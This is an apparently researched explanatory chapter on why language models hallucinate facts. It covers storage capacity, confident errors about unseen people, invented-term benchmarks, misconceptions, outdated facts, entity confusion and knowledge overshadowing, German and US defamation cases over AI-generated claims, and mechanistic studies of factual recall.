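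How much a model can store also depends on how often each fact appears in training. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, measured stored knowledge in bits. In their data a birth date is one of 12 × 28 × 200 = 67,200 possibilities, so it takes log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits to specify, and a whole profile takes about 48. Their models, which had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, could store about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. Each statement of the fact counts as one exposure, whatever its wording. A single pass over the web might expose a model to the capital of the United States a million times and to the birthplace of Halina Borek once.

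At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less information than that. The capacity figure extrapolates from models at most a fourteenth of that size, but it suggests that limited capacity isn't why a large model fails to learn a person's birthday.

The rest of the training text is a bigger obstacle, especially for rare facts. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were "junk" without useful facts, the model's capacity for facts with 100 exposures fell by a factor of 20. For facts with 1,000 exposures, it fell by a factor of only 1.3. When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of the useful text, much as a web address might mark a page as coming from Wikipedia, the loss at 100 exposures shrank from twentyfold to twofold.

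They also tested compression, which people use to run models on cheaper hardware. Rounding each parameter to 8 bits made almost no difference, but rounding to 4 bits cut the capacity by more than half. So a compressed copy may get facts wrong that the original model gets right.

### Recall and confident error arrive together

None of this explains why a model gives a definite answer when it lacks the fact. To find when in training this begins, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained a model with 44 million parameters on invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li and measured the probabilities it gave to each fact throughout training.

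The model learned in three phases. In the first, which was very short, it learned what sort of answer belongs in each place. There were 800 possible birthplaces, and a model that can't tell people apart does best by giving each a probability of 1 in 800. Performance plateaued at that level in the second phase, while the model formed the internal connections that carry information from a name to a fact. The plateau lasted longer when the data included more people. In the third phase, the model began to recall facts about individuals.

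Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on people who were in none of the training biographies. The best possible prediction for these people is still to give every city a probability of 1 in 800, and during the plateau the model's predictions were about that good. With more training, the model began to recall the people it had trained on, but its predictions about the new people got worse, becoming confident and wrong. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that such errors may accompany accurate recall in current language models. A plausible explanation is that the connections that lead from a familiar name to a city also lead to a city when the name is new.

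The model was less confident about people who weren't in its training text than about people who were, so its probabilities gave some information about which answers to distrust. But every biography in the training text stated a birthplace, so the model had no examples of biographies that left it out. It was also a small model without post-training, so a finished chatbot might behave differently.

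The experiment also showed that the plateau was shorter when some people appeared far more often than others, presumably because the model could form its connections on the frequent names and reuse them for the rest. But the model then learned about the rarest people more slowly. Zucchet and colleagues describe earlier work by Chang and colleagues in which each encounter with a fact raised its probability slightly, and the gain faded until the next encounter. If a fact appears only at long intervals, the model may forget it almost as fast as it learns it.

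### Questions about things that do not exist

Finished chatbots can also be tested on unfamiliar terms and names. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) contains more than 60,000 made by recombining parts of real ones. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", and pieces of conference names became "Methods in Intelligent Human". Jung and Gonen discarded any that occurred in a collection of 2.3 trillion tokens of text. They then asked models whether each thing existed, what it meant, when it originated and where it was discovered or took place. Their hallucination rate is the share of all these questions on which the model did not abstain. AA-Omniscience uses a different denominator for its rate of the same name.

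Six open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters answered questions on the whole collection. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest failure rate, 7.3%, and Google's Gemma 3 12B the highest, 73.3%. On average, the six models failed to abstain 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what it meant. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Jung and Gonen tested on a subset, went wrong on 3% of questions about whether an invented term existed and 35% of questions about its meaning. A user who doubts that something exists is therefore better off asking that directly.

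To test whether models treat invented concepts like obscure real ones, Jung and Gonen asked the same questions about real concepts that occur at most 15 times in the 2.3 trillion tokens and common ones that occur at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, type of concept and question, abstention rates for invented concepts correlated strongly with those for rare concepts (0.755) and weakly with those for common ones (0.322). A model that readily explains "entermolecule chemistry" will thus tend to answer readily about a rare disease too. Its answer about the disease may still be right, so the correlation shows how often models answer, not how often they are wrong.

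The rates for invented terms probably overstate the number of false statements. One of the supposedly non-existent terms is "levamisole dermatitis", but levamisole is a real drug that can damage the skin. A model that explains the term as a skin reaction to levamisole has made up little or nothing, yet Jung and Gonen would still count the answer as a hallucination. Invented festivals and elections avoid this problem, since any location a model gives for an event that never took place is false.

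In another respect, the rates are too low. Jung and Gonen checked the specific claims in 64 responses that counted as abstentions. In eleven of them (17%), the model declined to explain the invented term but then said something false about a related, real one.

### Misconceptions

A model can also learn a false claim because it appears often in the training text. Cracking your knuckles does not cause arthritis, but many people have written that it does. A model will sometimes repeat the claim because it has learned its training text well.

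In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans built TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat people's misconceptions. It has 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and finance that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. The best model they tried, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Answers that made no claim counted as truthful. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family, though they do better on most tests. GPT-3's score was low partly because the team had selected many of the questions for being ones it got wrong, so the score does not measure how often GPT-3 repeated misconceptions in ordinary use.

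Post-training then improved the scores more than size had. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 before post-training was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on a multiple-choice form of the test, but improved greatly afterwards. The same year, Meta reported that post-training had raised the largest Llama 2 model's share of truthful and informative answers from 50% to 64%.

One would expect this if the model has stored both the myth and its correction. Many web pages explain that knuckle-cracking is harmless, and post-training can make the model favour what they say. Post-training can't produce Halina Borek's birthplace in the same way, because the model has no second version to favour. False statements caused by misconceptions are therefore easier to reduce than those caused by rare facts. However, TruthfulQA has become a weak measure of progress, because its questions and answers have been public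 since 2021 and a recent model may have trained on them.

### Facts that have gone out of date

Some false statements were true when the training data ended, such as the answer "Tokyo" to the question about the latest Summer Olympics. Mallen and colleagues mention that stored knowledge can quickly become obsolete as one of its weaknesses.

A model may state an outdated fact even when its training data include the change. Suppose that 400 web pages a year name a town's mayor. One mayor served for 15 years, and a successor took office six months before the training data end. The old mayor's name is then on 6,000 pages and the new mayor's on 200. A model that ignored dates would give the old name a probability of about 97%. Real models do use dates to some extent, but much present-tense writing is undated.

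Unlike a guess about a rare fact, an outdated answer comes from a fact the model saw many times in training, so the model should give the same answer with high confidence however the user words the question. Popular subjects are affected too, since well-known offices change hands as often as obscure ones. An old news report will also appear to confirm the answer, so a reader who checks it needs a recent source.

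Teaching a trained model new facts by updating its weights is hard. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their finished model on facts about new people, it quickly lost much of what it had stored about the old ones before it learned much about the new ones. This is one reason to have chatbots look up current facts instead.

### What larger models have and have not changed

The early studies seem to disagree about how much a model's size helps with rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found that larger models did better mainly on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA, a model with 6 billion parameters got about 15% right, one with 20 billion got 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 got 19%. Kandpal and colleagues, however, concluded that size helped greatly with rare facts too.

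Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy on rare facts rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, so each further gain required multiplying the size of the model. Extending this line, they estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. Even the smaller figure is thousands of times the size of BLOOM, but the two differ by a factor of at least a thousand, so neither should be treated as precise.

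More text of the same kind would not help much. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections of training text and found that largely the same facts were common or rare in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. A developer who adds another web crawl mostly gets more pages about subjects the first crawl already covered.

The forecast assumed, however, that developers would keep training models the same way. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend having a small model reword rare but important text before training, to supply the varied versions that the web lacks. Developers publish little about their training methods, so it is hard to say how much such rewording has contributed, but the rise in AA-Omniscience accuracy since 2025 shows that models now store more knowledge. The facts in that test are not necessarily rare in the training text, so the rise doesn't refute the forecast, but it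 does show that the percentages from 2022 and 2023 can't be assumed to hold for a current model.

Increasing model size has helped less with abstention. Jung and Gonen compared models of different sizes on subsets of about 1,000 invented concepts each. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model failed to abstain.

| Model | Does this term exist? | What does this term mean? | Where was this event or thing? |
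|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 17 | 23 | 33 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 3 | 8 | 16 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 4 | 14 | 43 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 14 | 26 | 4 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 11 | 51 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (size not public) | 3 | 35 | 36 |

Within the Qwen family, the rates fall as models grow to 14 billion parameters, then rise again. The larger Llama model does much worse than the smaller one, except on questions about whether the term exists. Larger models may do worse because they have more related material from which to assemble an answer, but the table can't confirm this, since models of different sizes may also differ in their post-training. A low rate also has a drawback, because the models that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, tended to abstain more on common real ones too.

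All these models are much weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their rates are weak evidence of how a current flagship would perform. The comparisons between model sizes are more informative because they show that a model can gain knowledge without getting better at recognising what it doesn't know.

Reasoning models did not do better as a group. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B named a place for 80% of the invented events and things when set to low reasoning, and for 68% when set to medium, so longer reasoning did not itself cause the high rate. Jung and Gonen counted only runs where the model reached a final answer.

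Specialist training gave mixed results. When asked about invented medical terms, Google's medical model MedGemma 4B failed to abstain 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general model Gemma 3 4B. Another medical model, BioMistral 7B, did worse than its general counterpart, failing to abstain 76% of the time against 67%. When asked about invented legal terms, the specialist model SaulLM 7B supplied an answer 90% of the time, compared with 64% for the general model Mistral 7B.

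## Cause: confusing people who share a name, a similar name or a story

A model can also make a false statement about one person by using facts that are true of another, an error called entity confusion. Rarity alone does not explain it, since the model may have seen both people's facts many times. The table below illustrates three forms of entity confusion, and a related error, with Halina Borek, the imaginary schoolteacher from Radom. Suppose that a violinist has the same name, that a painter is called Helena Borek, and that the teacher grew up speaking German and once testified at the trial of a headmaster who had stolen school funds.

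| Error | False statement about the teacher | Where the detail comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Merging people with the same name | "She played in the Warsaw Philharmonic." | The violinist |
| Swapping similar names | "Her paintings hang in a Kraków museum." | Helena Borek |
| Guessing from how a name sounds | "Her first language was Polish." | People with Polish names in general |
| Giving a person the wrong role in a story | "A court convicted her of theft." | The headmaster |

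The guess about her language does not strictly confuse two people, since the model does not take the language from any particular person. It belongs with the others because the model is again wrong because of her name.

One recent estimate suggests that entity confusion is common. In *FactNet*, Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026) drew 2,000 facts from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, split equally among dates and periods, people and organisations, quantities, and places. They turned each fact into a question and asked two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B, to answer it without any documents. GPT-4o was wrong on 34.1% of the questions it answered and Qwen on 38.4%. Each model declined fewer than 3% of the questions.

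Of the wrong answers, 34% confused one entity with another, typically a related one with a similar name. Wrong dates made up 28%, such as a date of death given as a date of birth, and wrong values made up 24%. The remaining 14% included inventions with no visible source. If GPT-4o's errors divided in the same proportions, it confused entities in about 12% of its answers (0.34 × 34.1%).

Shen and colleagues do not explain how they sorted the errors, and their categories overlap. If a model gives the violinist's birthday as the schoolteacher's, the answer is both a wrong date and an entity confusion. The 34% is therefore rough, and the true share could be higher if some of the wrong dates belonged to namesakes.

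### One name, several people

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (2025) describes two difficulties with names. A model has to work out which person a shared name refers to, as "Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle. It also has to recognize when different names refer to the same thing, as "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby" refer to the same team.

When two people have the same name, the model receives the same tokens for both, and only the surrounding words can distinguish them. Allen-Zhu and Li's classifier could extract a person's facts from the model's internal state as soon as the name was complete, so for a shared name that state presumably carries facts about both people.

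*When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) tests whether models can tell if two mentions in historical sources on the Mongol world refer to the same person. Given only the names, every generative model got all seven pairs of misleadingly similar names wrong. Given details from the sources, the models got 88% to 100% right on 98 pairs that crossed languages, and 87% to 100% on 60 pairs that crossed scripts. Seven pairs is a very small sample, and anyone who saw only two nearly identical names might reasonably conclude that they meant the same person. But the results on the larger sets suggest that recent models can usually tell people apart when the input includes dates, relatives or a political setting.

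Older models often confused people who shared a name, even when the input contained details that distinguished them. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) picked 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a name. Each name belonged to 4.6 entities on average. For each name, they gave the model the five best-matching Wikipedia passages and told it to write a biography using only those passages. The passage titles often indicated which namesake a passage described, for example "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)".

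Meta's Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining the birth year of the swimmer of that name with the death year of a different Dick Hanley, known for American football. The two dates together fit neither man, but they make a plausible lifespan, and a reader who looked up each one separately would find support for both.

FActScore, the claim-by-claim measure, gives this biography 100%, because it checks each claim independently and accepts support from any Wikipedia article. Chiang and Lee therefore devised a stricter score, D-FActScore, which works in four steps:

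1. Split the text into single claims, as FActScore does.
2. Group the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same individual.
3. Find the Wikipedia entry that best matches each group.
4. Check every claim in the group against that entry alone.

D-FActScore is the share of all claims that pass this last check.

Suppose a biography of Dick Hanley makes ten claims, seven true of the swimmer and three true only of the football man. It would score 100% on FActScore and 70% on D-FActScore. If the text instead explained that there were two Dick Hanleys and described each in turn, the claims would form two groups, each with its own article, and both scores would be 100%.

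Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models by hand. The last two columns give averages per biography.

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People a reader would see | People whose facts appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (March 2023 version) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

The gap between a model's FActScore and its D-FActScore measures how often it merges people who share a name. Llama's gap was 16.4 points, so about one claim in six was true of a namesake but not of the person the text seemed to describe. ChatGPT's gap was 6.2 points, mainly because its output usually stated that several people shared the name. Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama was good at copying sentences from the passages, which kept individual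 claims accurate, but worse at distinguishing which person each sentence was about.

A larger model hardly helped. On all 500 names, Llama 2 70B scored 86.4% and the 13B model 86.0% on an automatic version of the score. The automatic version is lenient. It gave the 100 hand-scored Llama biographies 86.4%, while hand scoring gave them 78.4%. The larger model included facts about more people but didn't separate them better.

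D-FActScore also misses some errors, because it compares the claims with whichever person they fit best, even if the user meant someone else. An accurate biography of the wrong Dick Hanley scores 100%. This made sense in Chiang and Lee's test, because the prompt gave only a name and a biography of anyone with that name was acceptable. But if someone asks about the schoolteacher and gets the violinist's biography, the answer is false and lowers neither score.

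### When the more frequent fact wins

When a model answers from its weights, it can mix up facts about two people, and it tends to give the ones that were more frequent in its training data. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that was asked for a famous singer in North Korea and named Kim Jong Un. The model associated "North Korea" with him so strongly that the word "singer" had little effect. Models can confuse works in the same way. When asked who wrote a paper called *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, DeepSeek-V3 answered "Kaplan", who wrote a better-known paper on scaling laws.

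To study the effect under controlled conditions, Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial text. The text contained two sets of statements that shared some words but ended differently, and one set was more frequent than the other. "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day" have this structure. The first word is shared, the second tells the phrases apart, and the third is the answer. If the model writes "Happy Groundhog Year", the frequent phrase has overshadowed the rare one, although every phrase in the training text was correct.

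They measured overshadowing as a ratio, R:

R = p(frequent answer | rarer prompt) / p(frequent answer | frequent prompt)

For example, if a model completes "Happy New" with "Year" 90% of the time and "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" 45% of the time, R is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues then varied one of three quantities at a time and held the other two constant:

- P, the number of frequent statements in the training text divided by the number of rarer ones. They tried ratios from 2:1 to 100:1.
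- L, the length of the whole prompt divided by the length of the part that tells the two cases apart. "A famous singer in North Korea is" has seven words, of which only "singer" rules out Kim, so L is 7.
- S, the size of the model.

In each case, R rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the quantity:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c)
R(L) = β log(L / L_c)
R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

Here α, β and γ are the slopes of the three lines, and P_c, L_c and S_c are the points where each line reaches zero. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from 2:1 to 20:1 adds as much overshadowing as going from 5:1 to 50:1. The lines can't continue indefinitely, because R can't rise much further once the model gives the frequent answer to both prompts.

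When two people have the same name, the name is the shared part, and a word such as "schoolteacher" tells them apart. If the violinist appears in 1,000 documents and the teacher in 10, the ratio P is 100. It is also 100 if the numbers are 100,000 and 1,000, so by Zhang and colleagues' formula, a far more famous namesake can overshadow even a well-documented person. This distinguishes overshadowing from the rarity that Kandpal and colleagues measured, where the number of documents about a fact mattered.

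The formula for L implies that a model should be less likely to answer wrongly when a question contains several identifying details than when a long question contains only one. Zhang and colleagues give an example with GPT-4o and Schrödinger's cat, the thought experiment in which a cat in a sealed box may be alive or dead. When a short question stated that the cat was dead when it went into the box, GPT-4o correctly put its chance of being alive at 0%. When the word "dead" appeared within a longer description of the box, GPT-4o answered 50%, as in the usual version of the story. This is one example rather than a measured rate.

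The formula has predicted error rates well in the laboratory, but there is little evidence for it elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues fitted the lines on artificial text and used them to predict how often models would err after further training on invented facts about places, times and other matters. On average, the predictions missed the actual rate by 8.0% of its value, which is four percentage points if the actual rate is 50%. The formula requires a count of every statement on the web about a real person and a namesake. Nobody can make that count, and Zhang and colleagues leave the problem open. For a real name, the formula can therefore be used to predict the likely direction of the error, but not a percentage.

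The finding that larger models show more overshadowing is less certain. An earlier study, *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024), also found this, but its five models came from different developers and ranged from 410 million to 7 billion parameters, so they differed in more than size. Zhang and colleagues included five sizes from a single family, which is a fairer comparison, but the largest had only 2.8 billion parameters. Neither study measured how the rate of overshadowing changes with size among models as large as today's flagship models.

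Chiang and Lee's results seem to contradict the idea that models favor the better-known person. When the passages covered several namesakes and the model wrote about only one, it chose the one with the most-viewed Wikipedia page just 45% to 55% of the time, which is close to chance because the passages covered 2.2 namesakes on average. The results probably differ because Chiang and Lee's models had text about each person in the input, while those of Zhang and colleagues had to rely on their weights, so fame should matter most when a model has no text to draw on.

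Zhang and colleagues also developed a method, CoDA, to correct the effect while the model is writing. It hides one part of the question at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without that part. If hiding a word such as "singer" barely changes the predictions, the model is probably ignoring the word, and CoDA lowers the probability of answers that were likely even without it. On one set of overshadowed facts, this raised the share of correct answers from 20.8% to 46.8% for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. The method needs access to the model's probabilities, which ordinary chatbot users don't have.

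Overshadowing may also explain why models swap similar names. Models split unfamiliar names into several tokens, so "Halina Borek" and "Helena Borek" may share most of their tokens, which would make L in the formula high. Zhang and colleagues did not test similar names of people, so this explanation is an extrapolation from their result.

### Guessing from how a name sounds

Researchers noticed models guessing from names before chatbots existed. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) looked at what BERT, a 2018 Google model that filled in blanks in sentences, gave as the native language of several French-speaking actors. BERT correctly gave French for Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, Spanish for Sylvia Lopez and Albanian for Orane Demazis. These errors make the correct answer weaker evidence that BERT had learned about Marais, because a model that had only learned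 to associate Jean with French would have given the same answer.

Poerner and colleagues took a standard test of factual knowledge and removed questions whose answers could be guessed from a name, to find out how much of BERT's apparent knowledge came from names. They first removed questions whose answer was part of the name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. Then they asked BERT which language, city or country a first name or surname was typical of, and removed a question if the right answer was among its top three guesses.

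The smaller version of BERT answered 29.2% of the original questions correctly. This fell to 22.3% after the first deletion and 20.2% after the second. A comparison model received a numerical representation of the person or thing, derived from Wikipedia, in place of the written name. Its score hardly changed (29.1% to 28.2%), which suggests that the remaining questions were not simply harder.

Personal names account for only the last 2.1 points of BERT's fall, but that figure is an average over many kinds of question, and the second deletion affected only seven kinds. It removed 58% of the questions about native language and 56% of those about nationality.

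Current models store far more information than BERT did, so they rely less on guesses about well-known actors. For an obscure person, the name may still be most of the information a model has. Guessing from the name is reasonable on average, since most people with Polish names have some connection with Poland. But it goes wrong for people whose lives don't match their names, such as emigrants' children, adopted people and those who took a spouse's surname. A developer who measures only average accuracy may not notice these errors, because the correct guesses keep the average high.

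### The right story, the wrong role

News reports of a crime name victims, witnesses, lawyers and investigators as well as the accused, and often carry a reporter's name at the top. All these names appear close to words such as "fraud" and "convicted". A model may learn that a name is associated with a story without learning what the person did in it. When it then writes about that person, it may follow the most common pattern in such reports and say that they were accused and convicted.

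Confusing the roles of people in the same story resembles overshadowing. A witness and a thief share a story, and only a short phrase such as "who reported the theft" distinguishes them. However, Zhang and colleagues did not test roles, and Shen and colleagues' breakdown has no category for them, so neither study shows how common the error is.

If the explanation is right, more text about a person can make this error more likely, even though it helps a model recall the person's birthday. If a court reporter has published 500 articles, the reporter's name appears next to 500 crimes, but perhaps only a handful of pages describe the reporter's own life. Whistleblowers and expert witnesses face the same problem.

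### False claims that reached the courts

Several people and companies have sued over false statements by AI systems. Courts have not needed to establish why a model made a false statement, so the explanations below are inferences from the wording and the known facts.

The clearest case of a model confusing similar names comes from Munich. In January 2026, a user asked Google whether the German publisher Verlagshaus24 was a scam. Google's AI Overview, a generated summary shown with the search results, falsely said that the publisher was known for dubious business practices and linked it to subscription traps. The regional court's judgment, LG München I (2026), records that six days later another version described the publisher as "also known as" Medienverlag24, a different company. Verlagshaus24 told the court that it had no connection with Medienverlag24.

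The two names share "verlag" (publishing house) and "24", and the false sentence treated them as two names for one company. Every complaint about one company therefore became a complaint about the other. Both summaries cited an article by a law firm, so the error probably arose while the system was combining web pages rather than recalling facts from its weights. After the publisher complained, new summaries warned users not to confuse it with the "dubious" company.

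A doctor in Germany found that Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers to searches, attributed another former university professor's conviction to him. The doctor had been a chief physician and professor at a university hospital until June 2026. A search for his name and the word "Freistellung" (suspension from duties) returned a text saying that he had been suspended, convicted of a crime and involved in several labour-court cases. All of this was false about him and concerned the other professor, according to Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, a lawyer's account of the case.

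Pfitzer does not say whether the two professors have the same or similar names, so the error may or may not come from confusing namesakes. Overshadowing would explain it even if the names were not alike. The doctor had recently left a university post, the other man was also a former professor, and the user's search added the word "suspension". All these details fitted the other man's story, and only the name pointed to the doctor. D-FActScore might not have caught the error, because if all the claims were true of the other professor, they would match his record.

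Cai reports in *Navigating the ghosts in the machine* that a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it replied that the complaint accused the American radio host Mark Walters of embezzlement. The complaint did not. ChatGPT may have given Walters the wrong role in the case. Alternatively, it might have been unable to read the complaint and made up a plausible defendant and accusation, because lawsuits usually have both. The second explanation doesn't require a prior link between Walters and the case.

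The statements about Robby Starbuck, a US conservative activist, are harder to classify. He sued Google in October 2025 over its former chatbot, Bard. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), his suit alleges that Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault and wrongly linked him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer. A Meta chatbot had earlier falsely stated that he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

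The statements about Spencer and the Capitol could be overshadowing, with prominent facts about other figures on the American right displacing the rarer facts about Starbuck. Nothing in the case indicates where the accusations of assault came from. They may belong with the answers that Shen and colleagues could not trace to any confusion. Starbuck says that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and that the chatbot told him so. The chatbot's statement is weak evidence, because a model generates accounts of its own workings the same way it generates any other text, and they can be just as false.

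### How the courts ruled

On 28 May 2026, the Munich court issued a preliminary injunction that forbids Google to repeat most of the disputed claims about the publisher and a subsidiary, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that the court distinguished AI-generated summaries from ordinary search results and treated the summaries as Google's own content. One of the court's reasons was that the summaries contained claims found in no source, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. Security Management reported that Google said it would appeal.

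On 24 September 2026, the regional court in Aachen followed the Munich court's reasoning and prohibited three versions of the text about the doctor. Google had twice received his objections and declined to act. The court remarked that Google would have found the statements were false if it had put those objections to its own AI. Both courts applied a German rule under which a company can be responsible for a false statement without being at fault, so it made no difference whether the system had mixed up two names or two stories.

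Courts elsewhere have given more weight to whether the provider was at fault. A court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI in the Walters case in May 2025. Cai reports that the Hangzhou Internet Court in China dismissed a student's claim over wrong information a chatbot gave about a university campus, because the provider had displayed warnings and taken precautions, and the student had shown no actual harm. Starbuck dropped his case against Meta. His case against Google is still at an early stage. On 24 July 2026 a judge in Delaware refused to dismiss it but did not decide whether Google is liable.

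## What happens inside the model when a name is familiar but the fact is missing

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to use the company's name to retrieve one fact about it. When a model's weights are public, researchers can switch off parts of its network and see which ones the answer depends on. Their experiments suggest that false statements arise at different points. The weights may not hold the fact, or the model may retrieve it and still output another word. If the fact is missing, the model may also fail to decline to answer.

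### Recall in three steps

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, called its internal state at that token, and every layer adds to this state. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, uses units called attention heads to move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The second, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on each token separately. The model computes the next token from the last token's state after the final layer.

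Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced how two early models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, completed about 1,200 short prompts each. They describe three steps:

1. **Building up the subject.** In the early layers, the MLPs add information about Beats Music to the state at the last token of its name.
2. **Passing on the relation.** Attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last token of the prompt.
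3. **Extracting the attribute.** In later layers, attention heads at the last token use the relation to pull "Apple" out of the subject's state.

To see what the first step adds, the team translated the model's internal state at the end of a name into the words closest to it. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". In the later layers, close to half of the top 50 words appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive early MLPs cut that share by about 88%, and switching off attention cut it by less than 30%.

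For the other two steps, the team stopped the last token from attending to certain words in a band of layers. Blocking attention to the relation lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%, and blocking attention to the subject, in somewhat later layers, lowered it by up to 60%. The last step does select the answer, because the right word ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's state before the attention heads moved it to the top.

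The team saw this extraction by attention in 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, which leaves nearly a third of the correct answers unexplained. The components involved in recalling facts also vary between model designs. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the role of early MLPs in GPT-style models but found that models based on Alibaba's Qwen store facts more in attention.

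For Halina Borek, the first step can add little beyond what her name suggests. The relation "was born in" still requires a place, so the last step produces a Polish city.

### Where recall breaks down

Geva and colleagues studied only correct answers. In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) studied wrong answers from three models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. For each error, they checked whether the right answer had ever ranked among the top 1% of the vocabulary in the MLP outputs at the end of the subject's name. They attributed the error to extraction if it had, and to the first step, building up the subject, if it had not.

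| Model | Wrong answers, of all prompts | Errors in building up the subject, of wrong answers | Errors in extraction, of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 25,478 of 50,682 (50%) | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 31,110 of 41,387 (75%) | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J 6B | 23,831 of 32,477 (73%) | 67.3% | 32.7% |

When the first step failed, the subject tended to be obscure and the answer was often nonsensical. When extraction, the last step, failed, the subject was often more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the right one, as North Korea is with Kim Jong Un. Models therefore probably fail at the first step when a fact is rare, and at extraction when a stronger association overshadows it.

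The distinction between the two kinds of error is better supported than the percentages. The top 1% of Llama 2's vocabulary is 320 tokens, and a common answer such as "France" might rank that high for many subjects even if the model hasn't stored the fact, which would inflate the share of extraction errors. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-J made more errors in the first step because it lacked general knowledge. But GPT-J answered slightly more prompts correctly than Pythia (26.6% against 24.8%), so a lack of general knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

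Much newer models also fail to produce facts they have stored. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the passage containing the fact, cut off just before the answer, and counted the fact as stored if the model usually supplied the answer. Then they asked four questions about the fact without the passage, and counted it as recalled only if the model usually got all four right.

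GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of those stored facts when they answered without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned first.

Rarity affected recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages, against 99.5% for the most-viewed fifth. It recalled 63.3% of the stored facts from the least-viewed pages, against 84.6% for the most-viewed. So a wrong answer about an obscure person with a Wikipedia page doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. The result doesn't extend to Halina Borek, who has no page. The passages, which averaged 116 words, may have helped the models guess some answers, although Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts.

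### A signal for familiar names

A model should decline to answer when it can't recall a fact, but to do so it needs some indication that recall will fail. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such an indication in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal state into many components, called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can often tell from examples what makes a feature active.

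The team asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the 2-billion-parameter model, one feature was active mostly on known names and another mostly on unknown ones, across all four categories. For example, "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men" activated the known-name feature, while the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men" activated the unknown-name feature.

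To test whether these features affect answers, the team "steered" the model by adding a large multiple of a feature to its internal state. Boosting the unknown-name feature made the chat version of the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Boosting the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly overall, but when asked about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player, the model invented details instead of declining as it had without steering. Gemma 2 9B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

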